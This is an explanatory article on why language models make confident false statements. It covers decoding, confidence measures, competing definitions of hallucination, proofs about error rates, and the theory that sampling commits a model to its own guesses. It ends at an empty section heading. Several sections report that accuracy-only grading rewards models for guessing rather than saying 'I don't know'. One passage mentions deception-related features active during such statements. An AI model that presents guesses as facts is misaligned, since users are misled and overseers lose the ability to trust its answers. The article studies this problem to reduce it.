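# Why language models state falsehoods with confidence, and methods for exploring their alternative answers

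## How a language model writes an answer, and what counts as a confident false statement

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer many questions correctly, but they sometimes give a wrong birthplace or an invented court case in the same tone as a fact. Researchers usually call a plausible false statement like this a "hallucination". They disagree about why it happens, and much of the disagreement is about how a model picks its words.

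### From probabilities to text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, the text "The study found that" might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

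A separate rule then picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. A model that works this way is autoregressive: its own output becomes part of its input. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) writes out with the chain rule of probability:

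p(t₁, …, tₘ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends only on earlier tokens, whether the user typed them or the model produced them. The formula is exact, because the probability of any text can be factored this way. But generating text requires choosing a token at every step, and the basic loop never removes a token once it is chosen. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, compare this to dictation rather than writing. A speaker can correct earlier words only by adding more.

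The rule that turns distributions into text is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, so that a token with a 20% probability comes up about one time in five. Most systems sample, and they adjust the distribution first with a setting called temperature. The model's last layer gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the temperature T enters when the program converts scores into probabilities:

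pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature T = 1, the distribution stays as the model computed it. A lower temperature sharpens it and a higher one flattens it; as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperature changes only how widely the program draws from the distribution, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that it "does not change what the model knows".

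The distribution comes from training. In the first and largest stage, the training program adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on a quiz sheet. Developers then train it on requests and suitable replies, and on human judgements of its output, to get an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Both stages may affect how sure a model sounds. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) write in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that base models rarely express doubt because the internet text they learn from is mostly authoritative in tone, and that there is growing evidence that the later training leaves models more overconfident than their base versions.

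### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a model where an obscure person was born, and the correct answer is Lille. After the words "She was born in", the model gives Lyon a 50% probability of coming next, Lille 30% and Nice 20%. For simplicity, each city name counts as one token.

Greedy decoding produces Lyon, and so a false answer, every time. Sampling at T = 1 produces the truth three times in ten. Other temperatures shift the odds as follows:

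| Temperature | Lyon | Lille (true) | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

No temperature makes Lille the most probable token, because the formula never changes the tokens' ranking. Greedy decoding is still reasonable here because, as Fingscheidt and his co-authors point out, taking the most probable token gives the lowest chance of error if the probabilities are good estimates. Lyon is the best choice according to the model's probabilities, but it is wrong.

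A continuation is any text that the model could produce from a given point onward. "She was born in Lyon" and "Her birthplace was Lyon" are two continuations of the user's question that give the same answer, so they belong to one answer group. Suppose the opening "She was born in" has a probability of 0.6, and "Lyon" follows it with a probability of 0.5. Then "She was born in Lyon" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the model gives the cities the same odds after every other opening, the other wordings add 0.2, and the Lyon group has a total probability of 0.5. Each continuation falls into exactly one group, and the probabilities of the groups add up to 1. "I don't know" would be a separate group, which has a probability of zero in this example. With real output, somebody has to decide which continuations belong together, and it is not always obvious, for example, whether "Near Lyon"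 should count as Lyon.

The finished sentence includes none of these probabilities. "She was born in Lyon" reads the same whether the model assigned Lyon a probability of 50% or 99%.

### Three meanings of "confident"

The word "confident" can refer to an answer's tone, its probability, or its stability when the user asks again. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods of measuring a model's confidence in much the same way.

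*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as confident in tone if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. "She was born in Lyon" is confident by this definition, but "I think it was Lyon" is not. Some researchers instead ask the model to state a number between 0 and 1 and treat that number as its confidence.

Probability is a matter of reading the distribution. The simplest measure, as Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, describe it, is the probability of the token that carries the answer, which is 0.5 for Lyon. Where an answer runs to m tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of their probabilities:

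exp( (1/m) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | earlier text) )

The same paper measures stability as the share of n sampled answers that agree with the most frequent one. If six of ten answers are Lyon, three are Lille and one is Nice, the score is 0.6.

An answer can easily have one of these properties without the others. If sampling picks Nice, the user reads "She was born in Nice", a flat assertion, even though the model gave Nice a probability of only 20% and most retries would contradict it. Something like this happened when Fingscheidt and his colleagues asked a small instruction-tuned Llama 3 model which river flows through Braunschweig, in Germany. The right answer is the Oker. Under three different sampling settings, the model named the "Ocker", which does not exist, then the Oste, then the Oder, each time as plain fact. The third answer contradicted itself by adding, in the same sentence, that the Oder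 does not flow through Braunschweig. Fingscheidt and his colleagues attribute the differences to the settings, but they report only one answer for each, so chance may explain the differences equally well.

A model can also give the same answer every time without assigning it a high probability. Under greedy decoding, the invented model answers Lyon on all of a thousand retries, though Lyon has only a 50% probability, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Agreement between retries is therefore informative only if the program samples, and a user who presses "try again" usually cannot see whether it does.

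An answer can also be stable but sound unsure. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.1 answered a question about how to bring on a sneeze that will not come. Across repeated samples, it chose the correct option, looking into sunlight, but hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "not completely confident".

Token probability can also mislead. In the example, the four tokens of "She was born in" have a joint probability of 0.6, and "Nice" has a probability of 0.2. The geometric mean over all five tokens is (0.6 × 0.2)^(1/5), or about 0.65. The sentence scores well because most of it is easy to predict, even though "Nice", the token that matters, is unlikely.

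A model can give a false answer high probability, even when the probability is measured on the right token. Simhi and her colleagues looked for errors that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters made with high certainty on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. They found such errors at rates between 9% and 43%. These errors recurred across differently worded prompts more consistently than other errors did.

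Researchers have not settled which measure best separates true answers from false ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. That result comes from small models that were simply asked for a percentage. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some comparisons that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probability, and others that favour agreement between samples. It finds that the ranking can change with the measurement method, even for identical answers. Hedges are also an unreliable guide, because the same hedging phrase went with very different internal confidence on different sets of questions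 in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then used it for any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. It later came to mean factual error in general. The older senses are still in use, and they conflict with the newer one. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination in the summarization sense, because it contradicts the passage, but it is factually correct.

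Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether the error must be stated confidently. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define the term by falsity, contradiction or lack of grounding, and don't mention how sure the answer sounds. Yona and her co-authors restrict it to errors delivered without appropriate qualification, so a suitably hedged error is only a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues also favor the narrower definition. In their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish such errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

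Kim's group also divides the narrow class in two. If rewording the question or changing the decoding settings produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because the knowledge was accessible. If nothing does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". In the invented example, ten samples at T = 1 would have a 97% chance of including Lille at least once, so the error would count as a semantic illusion. But a model that had only narrowed the answer to three French cities would pass the same test by luck, without knowing which city was right.

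The US standards institute, NIST, also uses "confabulation" as its official term, but in a broader sense. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to all confidently stated false content, and notes that some commenters object that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to machines. "Confabulation" may be open to the same objection, because doctors use it for the false memories of patients with brain damage.

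The University of Glasgow researchers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech that is indifferent to truth. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that a hallucination is a lapse in a faculty that normally represents the world, and that a chatbot has no such faculty. They consider even its true statements bullshit. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks, and that word prediction can track truth indirectly, as a compass tracks a magnetic field and still helps people find north. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word is also the true one. This reply works well for facts that thousands of texts repeat, but much less well for an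 obscure person's birthplace.

Scott Alexander's April 2026 essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that models' confident false statements are guesses. A pupil who does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question guesses, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Hardly anyone writes "John Smith" under every history question, although it would occasionally be right, because doing so would be embarrassing. Alexander says that a model feels no embarrassment and that its whole training consists of guessing. Even the smartest predictor can do little better than a common surname when completing "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". He had meant to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", citing findings that features related to deception are active inside models during such statements, but friends talked him out of it because the model has no better answer to conceal.

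His exam analogy is loose where he writes that training does not punish a wrong guess. In the prediction stage, the model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens rather than a single guess. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is Lille, a model that gave it 1% incurs a penalty of 4.6, and one that gave it 30% incurs a penalty of 1.2. The analogy fits better where somebody marks finished answers as right or wrong.

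The narrower definitions all involve a false claim made in an assured tone. A study has to measure the claim's token probability and its stability separately.

### The competing explanations

Four explanations for such statements recur in the literature. Each would explain the Lille example differently, but they are compatible, and different errors may have different causes.

*Statistical limits.* Some facts are rare in the training text and do not follow from any other fact, so even a model that matches its training text well must get some of them wrong. The 50–30–20 split may be the best any model could do with the same evidence.

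*Rewarded guessing.* Training and tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know", so they favour models that always answer. The fault in this case is that the fourth group, abstentions, has a probability of zero.

In *failed recall*, the model's parameters hold the fact, but the model does not retrieve it for this particular question. For example, the parameters store Lille, but the model answers Lyon because that association is stronger.

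When a model samples one token, it rules out most of the other answers, and it writes everything afterward to fit that token. After writing "Lyon", for example, it may describe a childhood by the Rhône. If it had sampled "Lille" instead, the same process could have produced a true paragraph.

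## What can be proved about training and false statements

Two of the four explanations, statistical limits and rewarded guessing, have mathematical proofs. Each proof depends on assumptions about facts, training data or grading. Researchers who disagree about whether models "must" hallucinate often start from different assumptions.

### The calibration theorem

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model would state falsehoods after ideal training. They assumed that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the world never changes, and that the model writes without a question from a user. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. By contrast, there is no statistical reason for a model to get comparisons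 such as 572 < 120,523 wrong, because it can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

The theorem also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to claims rather than tokens, adding together the probabilities of all the wordings of a claim, as the answer groups do in the Lille example. If a model is calibrated, the claims it produces with a given probability also have that probability, on average, in real text. This requirement is weak, since even a model that gave every possible claim the same probability would meet it.

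Some true facts never appear in the training data, and statisticians call their total probability in real text the missing mass. A calibrated model gives unseen claims, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. But nothing in the training data shows which unseen claims are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. For example, most possible claims about what a person ate for lunch are false. Nearly all of the probability given to unseen claims therefore goes to false ones.

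Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates it by the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose ten training sentences give birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of someone no other sentence mentions. The estimate is 2/10. If we remove one of the ten sentences at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the person it was about. A new sentence should therefore be about an unseen person roughly 20% of the time.

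In its simplest form, the theorem gives the following bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. The formula assumes that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. When H and n are very large, the last two terms are close to zero, and a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least about M. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that no other post mentions, then at least about half of such a model's claims about lunch will be false.

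The theorem uses once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts the model never saw. It doesn't imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that memorizes every fact in its training data, including those it saw once, and mixes in random unseen claims. Its hallucination rate is no higher than M, so nobody could prove a much higher bound in general.

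The theorem also doesn't account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear many times online, on authors' web pages and in indexes, so M should be low for them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause instead. They also acknowledge that models might do better with real text than with the idealized text in their analysis, for example because one document usually contains many facts.

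### From writing answers to judging them

The 2023 theorem has no questions in it and no way to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. They also derived the result from a more general one, which connects writing valid text to recognizing it. The proof turns a language model into a judge of validity:

1. Divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and p̂ the distribution the model has learned. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.
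2. Set up a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are responses drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.
3. Let the model's probabilities decide. If p̂ gives a response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, label it valid. Otherwise label it an error. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv.

The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

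|V| is the number of valid responses. To define δ, let T be the set of responses that the judge labels valid. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between how often the model produces responses in T and how often they occur in the training text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The judge can make a mistake by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid response. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For the second kind of mistake, suppose the rejected valid responses make up 30% of the training text. If δ is zero, responses below the threshold also make up 30% of the model's output. Very little of that 30% can be valid, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| valid responses and each one below the threshold has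 a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

The bound matters only if δ is small, and Kalai and his co-authors argue that ordinary pretraining makes it so. If the model produced responses in T too rarely or too often, scaling all their probabilities up or down by a common factor would reduce the training penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to this scaling has size δ, so δ is zero once training reaches a minimum, as long as the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

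### The birthday example

When the theorem covers questions, the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about a birthday, ignoring leap years, has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.0055.

Suppose the training data does not contain a person's birthday, and its answers to such questions always give a date. The model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It labels every error correctly and every valid test item wrongly, so err_iiv is 1/2. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 0.0055, or 99.45%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

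Real training data includes some birthdays and omits others. For this case Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question in the data. For a singleton rate of 20%, Kalai and his co-authors conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. That figure is the limit for very large N. With δ = 0, the formula gives 18% for a hundred million examples and less than 8% for a million. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model would err at most about 20.1% of the time with a hundred million examples. Kalai and his co-authors report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship.

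These percentages apply when users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions that person. Users who ask mainly about celebrities would see far fewer errors, and users who ask about their neighbors would see many more.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model produces the phrase only as often as it appears in that text.

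The general theorem also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. A better model can fix these errors, but it still could not deduce a birthday that was absent from its training data.

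### Why guessing can survive later training

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. The second half of the 2025 paper argues that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model assigns Lyon a 50% chance of being right, answering "Lyon" has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and abstaining scores 0. Even a randomly guessed birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Under this grading, abstaining never has a higher expected score than answering, whatever probability the model assigns to its answer.

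Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) The 50% guess now has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it is better to abstain. In general, an answer with a probability q of being right has an expected score of

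q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at q = 50% | Expected score at q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT used to have them. Kalai and his co-authors build on it by proposing that the question itself state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that the field's main benchmarks adopt the practice. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

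The published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment on this incentive, in which four models released in 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. The experiment also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

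It is almost trivial to prove that guessing maximizes the score. The claim that developers' pursuit of scores makes their models guess is harder to establish. It has to be tested empirically, and experiments that reward abstention give more direct evidence about it than the proof does. Kalai and his co-authors also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when given one may not do so in ordinary use.

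### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument to reach a broader conclusion. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns an output, and assume a "ground truth" function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. They say a model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it gets at least one input wrong.

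Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, list all the questions, and write down every model's answer to every question. Then define the truth so that it differs from model 0's answer to question 0, model 1's answer to question 1, and so on down the diagonal:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
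|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | *yes* | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | *yes* | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | *no* |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. If an answer can be any string of text, there are infinitely many possible answers, so the correct answer to each question can be chosen to differ from those of all the models up to that point in the list. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. The proof does not depend on the models' design or training data.

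However, the truth in this proof is an artificial function, constructed to differ from the models' answers. It is also computable, so some program that isn't on the list answers every question correctly. For any model chosen in advance, Xu and colleagues prove that there is some truth on which it fails, which is weaker than proving that there is one truth on which all models fail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) overlooks this difference when it applies the argument to a list of all computable models. That list would include the program that computes the truth, but the truth is constructed to differ from every program on the list. The argument does work for narrower classes, such as programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this class includes all current language models.

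*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), the closest thing to a published reply, strengthens the theorem but plays down its importance. It proves that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers on which every language model errs infinitely often. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. If users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, and so on, a model that fails on every question from number 20 onward errs on fewer than one in a million queries. Diagonalization doesn't show how often people ask the questions a model gets wrong.

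### Generation in the limit

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a model of learning that doesn't use probabilities. In this model, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a target language from a collection that the algorithm knows, then reveals the target's strings one at a time, eventually revealing all of them. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string it has not yet been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all the strings it produces belong to the target.

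For example, suppose the collection consists of the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on, and the adversary begins with 12. The target could be the multiples of 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, but 24 and 36 belong to all of these sets, so the algorithm can keep producing multiples of 12 without ever making a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved something close to the opposite of an inevitability result, namely that some algorithm succeeds for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be arranged in a numbered list.

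Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making errors forever and measure the fraction of steps at which it errs. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection that some algorithm can generate with a long-run error rate of β but none can generate with a lower rate. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. The 2024 result implies that these collections are all uncountable. Any collection of languages that have finite descriptions, such as grammars or programs, is countable, so the new results don't establish a minimum error rate for practical systems.

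Avoiding errors may reduce variety. If the target in the example is the even numbers, an algorithm that produces only multiples of 12 covers just a sixth of them. Panigrahi and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable collection, makes finitely many errors and still covers at least half of the target. Kalai and colleagues summarize related work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

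### What "must" means

Xu and his co-authors would say that a model hallucinates if it answers "I don't know" to everything, even though it never states a falsehood. They assume each question has one correct output, and "I don't know" is usually not it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) also counts silence and refusal as failures when discussing the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Refusal seems the right reply to that request, and either way it isn't a false statement.

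A model that always abstains makes no errors, and the theorem by Kalai and his co-authors allows for it. Suppose the training text answers birthday questions with a date 90% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. The model says "I don't know" every time, so δ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Its judge rejects the right date, which makes err_iiv 0.45. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 2 × 0.45 − 0.0055 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero and therefore consistent with no errors. A model must err, however, if it reproduces the frequencies of its training text. The 2025 paper describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a system with a database and a calculator that answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects inevitability because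 models can abstain. None of the theorems determines how many questions a general-purpose assistant could answer without guessing.

The bound formally holds for assistants too, but the argument that δ is small applies only to pretraining. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. This is a different measure from δ, but it suggests that later training can increase δ.

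Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", whereas the summary of a talk by Vempala, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, lists destroying calibration among the harms of current grading. The statements are compatible if they use "calibration" in different senses. For example, an assistant that abstains whenever it is less than 75% sure departs from the frequencies of its training text, but its answers match its confidence.

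These results all concern error rates or the existence of errors, so they can't show why a model gave a particular false answer. But according to the account based on unseen facts, each wrong answer should have a low probability and change from one attempt to the next. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The recurring high-certainty errors that Simhi and her colleagues found don't fit this pattern. Failed recall more likely explains those errors, because the models could otherwise answer the questions.

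The theorems also do not account for how a model generates text. Kalai and Vempala argue that producing one token at a time is not a statistical cause of error, because the chain rule of probability is exact, though they allow that it may cause computational difficulties. But the decoding rule can matter a great deal. Suppose a calibrated model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, at about 0.25% each. Sampling produces a false date almost 90% of the time. Choosing the most probable complete answer would always produce "I don't know". Greedy decoding instead chooses the most probable token at each step. If every answer with a date begins with "She was born on", it picks "She" over "I" by 90% to 10% and always names a date.

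## The theory that sampling commits a model to one possibility

The commitment theory addresses what happens after the first false word, which the theorems about error rates do not cover. According to this theory, a next-token distribution averages over several possible versions of the facts. Sampling a token favours one version over the others, and the model then continues as if that version were true.

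### The distribution as an average

A biographer usually knows where her subject was born. A model that predicts the biographer's next word may not. Its best prediction is then an average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is:

p(token) = Σ p(token | possibility) × p(possibility)

All these probabilities are conditional on the text so far. In the Lille example, the possible birthplaces are Lyon (50%), Lille (30%) and Nice (20%). Suppose the model is about to name the river the woman grew up near, and that it writes "Rhône" with a probability of 98% if she was born in Lyon and never otherwise. Before any city appears in the text, "Rhône" has a probability of 0.98 × 0.5, or 49%.

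Each new token changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

p(possibility | token) = p(token | possibility) × p(possibility) / p(token)

If biographers write "born in Lyon" only about people from Lyon, the new weight of that possibility is 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

| | Before the city | After "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Lyon | 50% | 100% |
| Born in Lille (true) | 30% | 0% |
| Born in Nice | 20% | 0% |
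| Probability of "Rhône" | 49% | 98% |

The model is now nearly certain of the invented river, although it gave Lyon only 50% and only a random draw has happened since. The token probabilities would show one uncertain word followed by several with high probability.

The shift can begin before the model names a city. For example, the model might open with "She grew up near the" and then sample "sea". The probability of "sea" is 90% if she grew up in Nice, 10% if in Lille and 5% if in Lyon. Its overall probability is 23.5%, so sampling it raises the probability of Nice from 20% to (0.2 × 0.9)/0.235, or about 77%.

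No part of the program lists these possibilities. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that in practice nobody knows what the relevant hidden information is, so developers train the network to predict the next token directly. One can also write any distribution as an average of this kind in many different ways, so the first formula cannot be wrong by itself. But researchers can test whether a model's later predictions shift as if its own tokens were evidence.

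### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind used a game to show why such a shift is a mistake. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many games, but the records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

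Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box that the expert opens. Before the expert acts, the model correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there:

P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) + 0 × P(Θ = 2 | A = 1) = 1

This prediction is also correct, because the expert never opens the wrong box. If the model plays the game itself, drawing a box from its own 50–50 distribution, it will find the frog half the time. But if the program feeds that draw back to the model as though the expert had made it, the model applies the same formula and predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it drew. Ortega and his co-authors call this a delusion.

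The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it. A random draw caused the model's choice. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the same distinction with a garden sprinkler. Seeing that a sprinkler has been running is evidence about the season, because people water more at some times of year. Turning it on yourself tells you nothing about the season. An action of this sort is an intervention, written do(A = 1), and the calculation leaves out the link between the action and its usual cause:

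P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The model's predictions now remain uncertain until somebody opens the box, as they should, because the model can use the result of its choice as evidence but not the choice itself.

A second example shows how the delusion affects behaviour over time. A slot machine has five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and his colleagues had a program imitate this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. When the program counted its own past choices as evidence, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times in one run, though that arm paid out only five times. It settled on a wrong arm in another run and found the best one in a third. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was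 mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

Three runs of each kind only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic behind it is general. Suppose the first pull is on arm 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so it should lower the probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. But an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. A program that mistakes its own pull for the expert's therefore treats the pull as stronger evidence for arm 3 than the loss is against it, and raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

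For a language model, "Lyon" is like the box. The people who wrote the training text mostly knew where their subjects were born, so a birthplace in that text is good evidence. A birthplace that the model drew is not. Ortega and colleagues write the difference for a four-word text in which the model supplied the second word and a person the first and third:

P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

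A model trained only to predict text computes the left-hand side. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text now states that Maxwell is the author, and the model bases its next prediction on that text, so it commits further to its guess.

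If the model treated "Lyon" as an intervention, the weights would stay at 50, 30 and 20. It would then have to predict what a writer who knew that the woman came from Lille would put after "She was born in Lyon", which is presumably a correction. Published text contains few such corrections, because writers usually delete their mistakes, so a base model has few examples to learn from.

### When training removes the delusion

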